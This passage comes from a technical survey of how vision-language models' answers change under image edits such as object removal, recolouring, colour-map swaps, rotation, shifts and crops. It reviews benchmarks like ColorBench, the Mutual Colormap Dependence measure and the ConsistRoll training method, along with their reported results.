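- Attribute asks for counts of parts, such as the legs of a five-legged chair. Accuracy was 14–26%.
- Language Elicitation asks about things that the image does not reveal, such as the contents of a closed box. Accuracy was 11–58%.

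Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average over the four sets, at 31.3%, and Grok-4.3 had the lowest, at 17.8%. In the edited Context images, the models recognised the new object 52–88% of the time but correctly said the old one was not visible at most 33% of the time.

The scores do not show how often these models fail in general. Gemini's 0% on Context is largely a result of the filter, since Gemini solved about half of the original candidates. The other models probably share some of its weaknesses, so the filter lowers their scores too. The specifications also require a replacement of similar size, colour or outline in a crowded scene, so a model that reports tape may be relying on what warehouses usually contain, or it may have mistaken a small bagel for a roll of tape.

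Newer models still failed often on a benchmark without such a filter. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from a real photo. Three annotators who did not know which photos were originals correctly reported the part as not visible in 98% of their answers on edited images. In October 2026, nine models correctly reported this for 40–70% of the edited images, although they answered 94–100% of the originals correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47% on the edited images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 70%.

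### Evidence that the question does not name

IV-VQA and CARETS keep the objects that the question or answer names, but the answer can depend on other things in the image. In one IV-VQA example, the question is what colour a sauce is, and the edit removes a cup. Sauce is not one of COCO's 80 categories, so if it had been in the cup, the program would have erased both. In another, the question is which room the photo shows, and the edit removes a bowl. The rest of the photo still shows a kitchen, but the rule would also have allowed the removal of a small oven or fridge.

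*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) reduces this risk by using questions whose answers come with explanations and also protecting the objects that the explanations mention. For example, the oven stays if the explanation for "kitchen" mentions it.

*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) shows that the same edit can affect some questions much more than others. The researchers greyed out everything except a single object and asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 three questions about each image. The models' accuracy at choosing the scene from eight options fell from 96–97% to 53–59%, but LLaVA-1.5 could still tell indoors from outdoors in 94% of cases and InternVL3.5 in 85%. Many of the wrong scenes were sensible guesses, since accuracy was about 85% when the researchers accepted any scene in which the object occurs. The edit had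 therefore removed evidence needed for the scene question and widened the range of reasonable answers to it.

Naming the object seems like a fair invariance test, since removing the background left the object fully visible. LLaVA improved from 62% to 71%, while InternVL dropped from 91% to 76%. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) also finds that a scene helps models identify objects that fit it and distracts them from objects that don't.

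Vision models can sometimes identify an object from the background even after the object has been removed. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 vision models on photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Putting the object on a plain background reduced accuracy by 12 to 16 points. When the researchers painted out the object and kept the background, six representative models still named the right category for 13.3% of the images on average.

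Whether a changed answer is an error depends on how clearly the object can be recognised on its own. If a person can identify a bus without seeing the road, removing the road preserves the answer. But if a distant smudge is recognisable as a bus only because it is on a road, the road is part of the sufficient region, even though it does not appear in the question. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to show people the edited image without the original.

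### Questions about the whole image

The answer to a counting question depends on every instance of the counted object. A program can safely remove other objects if it correctly identifies which ones the question covers. For "How many animals are there?", the word list has to link "animals" to every animal category, or the program might erase the giraffes. A crop must also keep every instance, including any that the annotators missed.

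Such gaps do occur in COCO's annotations, where *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports missing objects and coarse outlines. Suppose annotators overlooked a small dog in the corner of a photo. The label for "Is there a dog?" would wrongly be "no", and CARETS would keep a random object and might crop the dog out. A model that correctly answers "yes" for the full photo and "no" for the crop would then fail. Agarwal and colleagues excluded many such cases from CV-VQA by requiring the number of outlines to match the human count.

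Open questions can have correct answers that no annotator gave. If a table holds a pizza and a cup, all ten annotators may answer "pizza" to "What is on the table?", though "cup" is also correct. The IV-VQA rule would allow a program to remove the cup, which shrinks the set of correct answers. Questions with words such as "only", "all" and "empty" have a similar problem, because removing an object that the question doesn't name can change the answer, for example by leaving the table empty.

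### Traces of the edit

An erased object can leave a shadow or a fragment, such as a cat's tail, that shows it was there, so Moon and colleagues had people retouch such images. Automatic removal is less reliable. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), an object detector still found the supposedly erased object in 20 of 100 images. Filling in the erased area can also introduce false content. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) finds that small faults in repainted areas change the objects and attributes in a model's captions, even when the image looks coherent.

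A model may also react to the repainting itself rather than to the object's absence. On IV-VQA, CNN+LSTM switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in about 7% of cases when the removed object covered less than 1% of the image, and in 8.7% when it covered 9–10%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute changed answers to reliance on the removed object, but even a shift of two pixels can change a model's answer. Whatever the cause, the change is an error as long as the correct answer stayed the same.

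A control edit can separate the two causes. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* compares erasing an object with repainting an empty area of the same size, and measures how much each edit changes the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". For two small models, repainting the empty area moved the log-odds by 0.32–0.41, while erasing the object the question asked about moved them by 2.8–3.8. When the question was whether the scene was indoors, erasing the object moved them by only 0.17–0.26, about as little as the control edit.

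Editing traces matter more as the repainted area grows. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, pasted an object from another camera angle into one of two views of a room and asked models which object did not fit. As a control, they cut an object out and pasted the same one back. GPT-5 picked that object 15.1% of the time, compared with 13.7% when the image was untouched, so the traces barely helped it. But when they enlarged the repainted box by 50% instead of the usual 5%, GPT-5's accuracy on the real task rose from 34% to 43%.

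If the expected answer after an edit is "absent", a model could score well just by detecting the edit. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) includes two controls for this. One leaves the lesion intact and repaints an area of the same shape elsewhere, so the correct answer is still "present". The other uses unedited images of patients without a lesion, which a model that says "absent" only when it detects an edit will get wrong.

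## Changing colours: ColorBench, greyscale images and scientific colour maps

Recolouring a photo leaves every object in place, so the tester only has to work out whether the answer depends on colour, not which part of the image it depends on. Colour can matter even when the question doesn't mention it, so the tester can't always tell from the wording.

### How ColorBench makes its variants

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well vision-language models understand colour. In ten of its eleven tasks, the model has to perceive colours or reason about what they show. Some of these questions mention colour, such as how many colours of trousers a photo shows, while others don't, such as which number is hidden in a pattern of coloured dots. The eleventh task, colour robustness, is an invariance test. The researchers took its photos and multiple-choice questions from CV-Bench,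 an existing benchmark, selecting questions whose answers do not depend on colour, such as "How many surfboards are in the image?"

A segmentation model first divides each photo into labelled regions. The program then recolours one of three areas:

- the whole image
- the object that the question asks about
- the largest region that is irrelevant to the question

ColorBench shifts the hue of one area of a photo by 90, 180 or 270 degrees around the colour wheel and leaves the other two colour settings, saturation and value, unchanged. Three areas and three shifts give nine variants per photo. People then removed changes that looked unnatural or were barely visible, which left 493 original photos. Some invisible changes are unavoidable because white, grey and black have no hue to shift, so a white bus stays white after all three shifts.

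The benchmark has 5,814 questions, which leaves 4,859 for this task. That is 71 fewer than 493 full sets of ten would contain, so the reviewers probably removed some individual variants and kept the rest of each set.

ColorBench uses the strict score from the first section, so a model passes a set only if it answers the original and all its variants correctly. If a model had a 93% chance of answering each image correctly, independently of the others, it would pass only 48% of the sets.

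### Results on ColorBench

Liang and colleagues tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table compares the robustness scores of seven of them with their accuracy on the ten tasks about colour.

| Model | Colour robustness | Accuracy on colour questions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% | 48.8% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 80.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% | 55.4% |
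| Gemini 2 Flash, reasoning step by step | 73.6% | 59.6% |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 52.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% | 57.4% |
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% | 32.6% |

*Scores on ColorBench, from Liang and colleagues.*

Larger models were generally more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score. GPT-4o did surprisingly badly when it had to answer with a single letter. For a photo of one bus, it counted two buses in some of the recoloured versions. When asked to reason step by step, it counted one bus each time.

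Liang and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model more confident in the correct answer and therefore less sensitive to colour. A simpler explanation is that reasoning makes GPT-4o better at counting, whatever the colours. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model also fails a set if it miscounts the objects in the original photo. The researchers also don't report how often GPT-4o would give ten correct answers to ten copies of the same photo.

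### Questions that depend on colour without mentioning it

One ColorBench question asks how many oranges a photo shows. The correct answer is one, and 28 of the 32 models changed their answers when the colours changed. On a question about surfboards, only one model did. A surfboard can be any colour, but an orange that has turned green looks like a lime, and "0" was one of the options, so some of those 28 models may have described the edited image correctly. The tester therefore has to screen the question as well as the edit, and checking that the answer is a number rather than a colour isn't enough.

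Recolouring can also make text harder to read. The bus in the invented street photo has a white route number on red paint. If the paint is pure red, a hue shift of 90 degrees turns it a bright yellowish green, and the contrast ratio between the digits and the paint falls from 4.0 to 1.3. This ratio is a standard measure of legibility and equals 1 when two colours are equally bright. Greyscale conversion would leave the number much easier to read than the hue shift would, because it largely preserves differences in brightness.

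A third difficulty arises when a question uses colour to identify an object. Some CV-Bench questions mark objects with coloured boxes, as in "the truck (highlighted by a red box)". If a tester shifted the hue of the whole image by 90 degrees, the red box would turn yellowish green and a blue box around another vehicle would turn pinkish red. "Truck" and "red box" would then refer to different vehicles. The tester would have to leave the boxes unchanged or update the colours named in the question.

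Changing the colour of the boxes can affect the results even when the question stays valid. *SciFigBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about diagrams in scientific papers, compares three pairs of box colours on three models. The scores varied with the colours, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Green and purple boxes produced higher scores than red and blue ones for all three models, even though they contrasted less with their surroundings, so poor visibility doesn't explain the variation.

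A tester cannot reliably find the colour-dependent questions automatically by converting the images to greyscale and seeing where models lose accuracy, because the change in accuracy depends on how each model uses colour. When Liang and colleagues did this for their ten colour tasks, accuracy fell on most of them. But about half of the models improved on images like those in colour-blindness tests, where coloured dots form a number. Most of the open models had scored below 30% on that task with the original images, so many of their answers were probably guesses. Most models also improved on optical illusions and camouflaged objects, where colour had misled them.

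If testers screen out every colour-dependent question, a model that ignores colour will do very well. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a robot-control model trained on images with altered lighting. On one set of tasks, its success rate was about 90% in both colour and greyscale. The tasks rarely involved objects that differed only in colour, so the model had learned to ignore colour. To detect this, testers need to include questions whose correct answers change with the colours.

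### One greyscale image, three questions

In MM-R³, greyscale was one of four styles, all paired with the same request for a description. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) asked three openly available models three different questions about greyscale images: what the object was, what colour it typically is in the real world and what colour it was in the image. The researchers collected up to five photos each of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas. They took the typical colours from an earlier dataset and from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and reduced them to ten basic colours.

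| Question | Correct answer for a banana after greyscale conversion | Molmo | mPLUG-Owl | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What object is shown? | Keeps: a banana | 53.0% | 57.1% | 61.3% |
| What is its typical colour? | Keeps: yellow | 44.5% | 25.6% | 4.1% |
| What colour is it in this image? | **Changes:** from yellow to grey | 23.4% | 14.9% | 17.3% |

*Accuracy on greyscale images, from Chen and colleagues.*

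The first two questions suit an invariance test and the third an equivariance test.

If a model calls the grey banana yellow in answer to the third question, a plausible explanation is that it is relying on prior knowledge. The model recognises the banana by its shape and associates bananas with yellow. When the question asks for a colour, that association can outweigh the grey pixels.

Chen and colleagues found good evidence that the association is present. They gave greyscale images to five image encoders (the components that turn an image into numbers for a model to process) and trained simple classifiers to predict each object's typical colour from those numbers. The classifiers were right for 40–44% of objects, although they had seen no objects of the same kind in training. Always guessing "white", the most common colour, would have been right for 14%.

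To check that the conversion had removed the images' actual colours, the researchers also converted photos of artificially recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to greyscale. Classifiers trained to predict the false colour from these greyscale images did little better than always guessing the most common one, but other classifiers could still predict the object's typical colour. A model that names a colour for such an image must therefore be relying mostly on what it has learned about the object.

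It is less certain that this knowledge caused the wrong answers, because a classifier can find information that the model does not use. In PaliGemma's language component, a classifier could identify the typical colour of 43% of objects, but the model named it for only 4.1%. Always answering "white" would have scored 14%. The model's answering habits must therefore explain part of that result, and Chen and colleagues mention such habits as a possible cause alongside knowledge of typical colours. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* attributes errors of this kind to how models resolve a conflict between an image and prior knowledge, rather than to a failure to see what the image shows.

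Some of the errors on the third question may also come from the expected answer. Chen and colleagues expected "grey" for every object, but 168 of the 708 kinds are typically white or black. A white goose can still look white in a greyscale photo, so "white" would be a reasonable answer. For the other objects, "What color is the object in this image?" is ambiguous. With a banana, for example, it can mean the colour of the real fruit or the colour in the picture. A greyscale photo doesn't show the real colour, and the request for a one-word answer discourages a model from pointing this out. A tester could reduce both problems by leaving out black and white objects and asking what colour the object has in the picture, whatever its colour in real life.

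The object question also needs screening, because greyscale preserves its answer only when shape, texture and brightness are enough to identify the object. It is doubtful that they are enough to tell a lemon from a lime. The encoders' representations were also less reliable for identifying objects in greyscale than in colour.

Coloured lighting, by contrast, changes the colours in the image but not the colour of the object itself. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) tests whether eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, give a colour patch the same name under different simulated lights. Their consistency ranged from about 68% to 85%. But when the calculation included only patches that a model had named correctly in neutral daylight, seven models tied at 73% and the other scored 50%. Most of the apparent differences between the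 models had come from patches that they named wrongly even in neutral daylight.

### When a colour map carries no information

Many scientific images, such as chest X-rays and microscope images, begin as grids of measured intensities, and a colour map assigns a colour to each value. A grey map runs from black for the lowest value to white for the highest, while a popular map called viridis runs from dark purple through green to yellow. Switching from one to the other changes the colour of nearly every pixel without changing the measurements.

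Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, used this to test whether models give the same answers when only the colour map changes. The map carries no information about the correct answer if three conditions hold:

- The tester chooses the map independently of what the image shows.
- The question is about the measured object, for instance its anatomy, its structure or the number of cells, and not about the colours.
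- The map keeps different measured values distinguishable and in a recognisable order.

The researchers drew every image with the same six colour maps and excluded questions about colour. All six maps become brighter as the measured value rises. Two repeat a colour, but only in two or three of their 256 steps. A rainbow map would have been a poor choice because it can create edges that aren't in the measurements and hide real ones.

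The second condition excludes some questions that sound harmless. Doctors in nuclear medicine often use a palette called Hot Iron, so its colours are legitimate evidence for the question "What kind of scan is this?" Redrawing the scan in viridis would remove that evidence. If a question asks for a value that has to be read from a colour scale beside the image, the tester has to redraw the scale as well.

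### The formula

Mutual Colormap Dependence, or MCD, separates the effect of the colour map from the random variation in a model's answers, which also accounted for some of the disagreement on MM-R³. Let pₖ(a) be the probability that a model gives answer a when the tester draws the image with map k, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities over all K maps. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers become more varied. Then

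MCD(I, q) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ).

The first term is the variation in the model's answers when the map can change, and the second is the average variation when the map stays the same. Their difference is the part that the map explains. It is 0 only if the model has the same answer probabilities under every map, and it cannot exceed ln K.

Suppose one model always answers "yes" under three of the six maps and "no" under the other three. The first term is ln 2, or 0.693, and the second is 0, so the MCD is 0.693. If another model ignores the map and answers "yes" half the time under every map, both terms are 0.693 and the MCD is 0. Both models answer "yes" half the time overall, so only repeated answers under the same map can distinguish them.

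The measure can be computed without knowing the correct answers, which is useful for the chest X-rays in the study because software extracted their labels from written reports and made some mistakes. It also detects changes that accuracy would miss, from one wrong answer to another or from an answer to a refusal.

### Asking about the same image again

Vohra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B on three sets of images. They asked 50 questions about 16 medical scans, asked whether each of 64 chest X-rays showed a particular abnormality, and asked for the exact number of cell nuclei in each of 200 microscope images. In every prompt, they told the model to ignore the colour map.

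As a first test, they collected one answer under each of the six maps and compared them with six answers to the same grey image. For nucleus counts, the entropy of GPT-5.4's six answers across the maps averaged 1.613, close to the maximum of 1.792 for six different answers. This made it look extremely sensitive to colour, but its answers to six identical grey images were almost as varied, at 1.606. Qwen's figures were 1.660 across the maps and 1.671 for the grey images. Claude's were 1.166 and 0.895, making it the only model whose counts clearly varied more when the colours changed. A tester therefore has to subtract the variation that a model shows on identical input to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the edit.

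For the X-rays, the researchers collected three answers per map, which let them estimate MCD itself. With so few answers, the formula usually gives a positive result even for a model that ignores the map. They therefore shuffled the map labels among each X-ray's answers 5,000 times and subtracted the average result from the estimate.

| Model | Disagreement across six maps | Disagreement across six grey repeats | Estimated MCD | Average after shuffling | Difference |
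|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.257 | 0.046 | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.236 | 0.196 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.045 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.299 | 0.227 | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.019 |

*Results for 64 chest X-rays, from Vohra and colleagues.*

The colour map had a statistically significant effect on all four models' answers. Qwen's answers were the least consistent, but most of that inconsistency also occurred when the image stayed the same. The effect of the map was more than three times as large for Claude as for any other model. For 29 of the 64 X-rays, at least one coloured map changed Claude's majority answer, whereas random variation in its answers to the grey images would have produced about 4 such changes. The 29 include 17 of the 37 X-rays that Claude had classified correctly in grey.

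Claude's average accuracy barely reflects this. It was 56% with the grey map and 49–58% with the coloured ones, because many of the gains and losses cancelled out. Qwen's accuracy fell from 54% with the grey map to 32–41% with the coloured ones, mainly because it declined to answer more often (8% of cases in grey, 27–38% in colour). A second instruction to ignore the colours had little effect. Of eight combinations of model and image set, it detectably reduced disagreement in one and increased it in another.

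Comparing six answers with six repeats takes few queries, but it can miss an effect. On the X-rays, it found no clear excess for Gemini and Qwen, although the test with three answers per map detected one. Grey repeats are also an imperfect baseline, because the amount of random variation can depend on the colours. When the map stayed the same, Claude answered more consistently on coloured X-rays than on grey ones, while Gemini answered less consistently.

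Identical repeats also don't prove that colour in particular caused the remaining changes. Half of the X-rays showed the abnormality in question, so a model could score 50% by always answering "no". Claude scored 56%, which suggests that it was close to guessing on many of them. On those, any small change to the pixels might change the answer, as the two-pixel shift did for the butterflies. Vohra and colleagues suggest adding images shifted by one pixel, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the colour map.

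## Rotating, mirroring and cropping: sorting questions by position

Shifts, rotations, mirror flips and crops move objects in a picture or cut off its edges. Most questions about a photo keep their answers after these edits, but questions about position or direction may not. A tester can therefore sort the questions by whether they depend on position, or make the edits so small that sorting seems unnecessary. Rosenfeld and colleagues used small edits for their main results and sorted the questions only for an experiment with large rotations.

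### Twenty-seven variants per image

They made the following variants of each image:

- eight horizontal shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, in which the pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other
- eight versions with a border of 4 to 16 pixels added to, or cropped from, every side
- two rotations, by 30 degrees in each direction, on a canvas large enough to hold the whole image
- three versions at 90% of the original size, two of them with a black or white border that restores the original dimensions
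- six versions with short red text near the centre, such as an instruction to answer "No"

The questions came from four benchmarks. NaturalBench has 7,600 samples and pairs each question with two photos that have different answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the image. SeedBench supplied about 14,000 questions of nine kinds. TextVQA supplied 5,000 questions about text in photos, and DocVQA supplied 5,000 about text in documents.

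Rosenfeld and colleagues measured stability by computing the entropy of a model's answers to the original and all its variants, using the formula that Vohra and colleagues used for colour maps. An item is stable if the entropy is 0, meaning all 28 answers agree. They ran the models without random sampling, so they did not need to subtract the variation between repeated answers to the same image.

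Entropy is less informative for unstable items because it ignores which answer belongs to the original. It is 0.154 whether one of 27 variants changes the answer or all 27 change it to the same new answer. The per-variant change rate is 4% in the first case and 100% in the second, so it is easier to interpret.

| Edit (variants per image) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-Vision | InternVL3.5-8B | GPT-4o |
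|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift (8) | 6% / 17% | 4% / 11% | 5% / 14% | 5% / 14% | 8% / 19% |
| Border or crop (8) | 7% / 17% | 4% / 11% | 5% / 13% | 5% / 14% | 8% / 18% |
| Rotation (2) | 8% / 17% | 7% / 14% | 16% / 27% | 12% / 21% | 8% / 15% |
| Smaller (1) | 8% / 8% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 8% / 8% |
| Smaller, with border (2) | 8% / 9% | 5% / 6% | 6% / 8% | 6% / 8% | 8% / 11% |
| Added text (6) | 9% / 25% | 4% / 9% | 5% / 13% | 5% / 12% | 34% / 92% |
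| All (27) | 7% / 36% | 4% / 23% | 7% / 36% | 6% / 32% | 14% / 93% |

*Per-variant change rate / any-change rate on NaturalBench, from Rosenfeld and colleagues. The GPT-4o figures cover 560 images.*

GPT-4o's any-change rate of 93% comes almost entirely from the added text. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested why such text has an effect. Text that named an answer changed 19.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, while random characters in the same place changed 6.4% and an empty box 4.3%, so most of the effect came from the text's meaning rather than from covering part of the image. Adding text is also a doubtful edit for questions about writing, as it was in MetaRA. On SeedBench, it changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for 58% of text questions, compared with 12–18% of other questions, depending on the kind.

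### Why the changes cluster

If each of the 27 variants had an independent chance p of changing the answer, the any-change rate would be 1 − (1 − p)²⁷. This formula gives the 86% mentioned earlier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 67% for LLaVA and 81% for InternVL. The observed rates are much lower, at 36%, 23% and 32% respectively, so the changes are concentrated in a minority of images for all three models.

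Newer models show the same clustering. When Wani and colleagues applied similar edits to SeedBench images, Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer on 7.9% of variants and 37.6% of images. Larger models were no more stable. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter version (53% versus 47%), but its any-change rate was also higher (67% versus 47%).

A likely reason for the clustering is that the unstable questions are difficult for the model. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stability under image edits and its confidence. The accuracy figures given earlier, 88% on stable items and 79% overall, imply roughly 60% on the unstable ones, which is not much better than guessing because most of these questions offer two options. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the instability, though. In the butterfly example, small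 shifts changed the probability of "yes" by a large amount, not just enough to cross the 50% line.

Stability in some models can also help predict correctness in another. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which items were stable for several small open models and trained a simple classifier on these records to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly. At a threshold where 92% of the answers it predicted to be correct were correct, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence at the same precision. Overall, Gemini answered 82% of the questions correctly.

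Instability is therefore a useful warning sign, but a stable answer can still be wrong. About one in eight of Qwen's stable answers on NaturalBench was wrong.

### Do small crops and shifts remove anything?

Rosenfeld and colleagues set their crops in pixels, so the assumption that a small crop removes nothing important is less safe for smaller images. Cropping 16 pixels from each side removes 7% of the area of a 1,024 by 768 pixel image, but 18% of a 400 by 300 pixel image. Wani and colleagues raise a similar concern about comparing models that resize images differently, because a 16-pixel shift is a different fraction of each model's input.

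A wrap-around shift deletes nothing, but it can split an object at the edge of the image. In the invented street photo, a shift of 16 pixels to the right could move the last letter or two of "Mill Lane" to the left edge. A person might then read the sign as "Mill La". The correct answer to "What is furthest to the left?" could also change from a building to a piece of the sign.

If crops often removed necessary content, they should change more answers than shifts do. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, borders and crops together changed answers about as often as shifts did, even on the benchmarks about writing. On DocVQA, the any-change rate was 17% for both groups. On TextVQA, it was 25% for shifts and 24% for borders and crops. Only SeedBench's text questions showed a gap, with 31% for shifts and 35% for borders and crops. The comparison could understate the effect of crops, because half of the variants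 in the second group add a border, which removes nothing. Separate rates would be a better test, but Rosenfeld and colleagues report only the combined rate.

The direction of the changes provides further evidence. An edit that removes necessary content should turn many right answers wrong and few wrong answers right. Wani and colleagues counted both for Qwen3-VL-2B:

| Edit | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Ratio |
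|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 694 | 618 | 1.12 |
| Border or crop | 725 | 642 | 1.13 |
| Rotation | 390 | 262 | 1.49 |

*Changes in correctness on SeedBench, from Wani and colleagues; the ratios are calculated from their counts.*

Crops and borders did nearly the same net damage as shifts, so missing content probably explains few of the changes. The assumption seems reasonable for averages over thousands of photos. For questions about things near an edge, a tester could avoid the remaining risk by adding borders of unequal width, which move the picture within the frame without cutting anything off.

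Rotation has a higher ratio. This would happen if rotated images were harder to understand, or if some rotations changed the correct answer but the labels stayed the same.

### Sorting questions with a language model

NaturalBench contains many questions that depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. For an experiment with larger rotations, Rosenfeld and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of the questions and asked it to pick out those whose answers would be affected. Their prompt defined three kinds:

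- questions about where something is relative to the image's borders, corners or centre
- questions about which way something faces, moves or points
- questions about order along the image's axes, such as the third object from the right

The prompt excluded questions about an object's own attributes, such as the colour of a car, and about relations within the scene, such as whether a cup is on a table. Claude classed a question about whether a man was wearing a grey suit as insensitive to rotation, and a question about whether a turtle sculpture was facing left as sensitive to it.

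The researchers then rotated the images in steps of 30 degrees, up to 330. Answers to the sensitive questions changed much more often, but many answers to the insensitive ones changed too. Only the changed answers to insensitive questions are clearly errors. To judge changed answers to the sensitive questions, a tester has to know the correct answer at each angle. A turtle that faced left faces right after a 180-degree rotation, but after 30 degrees it still faces mostly left, so the answer arguably stays the same. The squirrel question is ambiguous when the picture is upside down, because a viewer can tell from the tree which way was up.

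Models can generally recognise rotated objects, despite the errors on insensitive questions. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Choosing from seven options, all six named the main object in every photo and in at least 94% of sketches. Most did worse when the question was about the rotation itself. Asked whether rotating one image could produce another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right for 59% of photo pairs and 52% of sketch pairs, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 was the exception, scoring 99.5% on photos and 92% on sketches.

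Claude also made at least one sorting mistake. It classed as sensitive a question about whether a mural shows a woman with her right arm outstretched. Rotating a picture can't turn a right arm into a left arm. Mirroring can, so this question belongs in one group for rotations and in the other for mirror flips. A single label such as "depends on position" is too coarse, as these invented questions show:

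| Question | Rotated by 180° | Mirrored | Cropped, with every object kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cyclist in the left half of the picture? | **Changes** | **Changes** | **Doubtful:** the midpoint can move |
| Is the cyclist further left than the bus? | **Changes** | **Changes** | Keeps |
| Is the woman raising her right arm? | Keeps | **Changes** | Keeps |
| Does the curved arrow point clockwise? | Keeps | **Changes** | Keeps |
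| Is the cyclist behind the bus? | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| What number is on the card? (86) | **Changes:** it reads 98 | **Doubtful:** the digits run backwards | Keeps |

*Invented examples: what three geometric edits do to the correct answer.*

### Sorting by position words

*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions more simply, using a list of words to choose examples for a training method called ConsistRoll. The method modifies a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers each problem several times and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. ConsistRoll collects two answers for the original image and two for a rotated copy, instead of four for the original. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus 0.5 if the answer paired with it on the other image is also correct.

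This works only if the labelled answer is also correct for the rotated image. Zou and colleagues therefore searched the questions for expressions such as "left", "top", "behind", "north" and "clockwise", and treated any question with one as unsafe to rotate. About 7,000 of the 8,082 maths and logic problems contained none of these expressions. The rest stayed in the training data, but only with the original image and the ordinary reward.

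For rotations, this list excludes too many problems. A clockwise arrow stays clockwise when the picture turns, and a cyclist behind a bus stays behind it. If the rule matches single words, it also excludes every geometry problem about a right angle or a right-angled triangle. These mistakes do little harm, since the model still trains on the problem and only misses the bonus.

The list also lets through questions it should exclude. "What number is on the card?" contains no position word, but turning 86 upside down produces 98. "Is the line horizontal?" and "Which letter is this?" can fail in the same way, since a quarter turn makes a horizontal line vertical and an N look like a Z. These mistakes are more harmful because the label for the rotated card is still 86, so training penalises a model that correctly answers 98 and rewards one that answers 86. Requiring correct answers doesn't help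 when the label is wrong for the variant. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that images with a lot of text, and some counting questions, can break their assumption.

A language model used in place of the word list might still miss such cases. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) examines strings that turn into other readable strings when rotated by 180 degrees. Models could easily read a string in either form but had difficulty predicting the rotated form from the original, even when they received the string as plain text. A sorter that sees only the question has even less information, because it doesn't have the text on the card.

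Mirroring makes questions about writing even riskier. It turned route 18 into 81 and made the book title *Vermont Beautiful* run backwards, although neither "What is the route number?" nor the question about the book's title contains a position word. *Inverse-like Antagonistic Scene Text Spotting via Reading-Order Estimation and Dynamic Sampling* (2024) lists mirrored text among the cases that are hard even for systems built to find and read writing in photos. If a vision-language model changes its answer to such a question, it may be because the writing has become hard to read.

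### What ConsistRoll gained

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the average score on maths benchmarks, from 50.3 to 50.6, while ConsistRoll raised it to 52.8. On general visual questions, ordinary training lowered the score from 71.8 to 67.8, while ConsistRoll raised it slightly, to 72.3, so most of ConsistRoll's 4.5-point lead over ordinary training came from avoiding that drop.

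The bonus mattered more than the rotated images. Adding the images alone raised the overall average from 54.9 to 55.4, and adding the bonus as well raised it to 57.5. A bonus for agreement, whether or not the answers were correct, produced only 55.2. This fits the results of Chou and colleagues, whose method made models far more consistent but only slightly more accurate.

Zou and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 754 geometry problems and rotated copies of them. They count a pair as consistent if the model is right on both images or wrong on both, so two different wrong answers count as consistent. By this measure, consistency was 82.1% before training, 84.1% after ordinary training and 87.5% after ConsistRoll. The model was right on the original but wrong on the rotated copy for 65 pairs after ordinary training and 43 after ConsistRoll.

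These experiments vary the size of the bonus and the kind of edit, but none of them removes the word filter. They show that rewarding consistency can help, but not how much of the benefit depends on sorting the questions.

### Keeping the position questions

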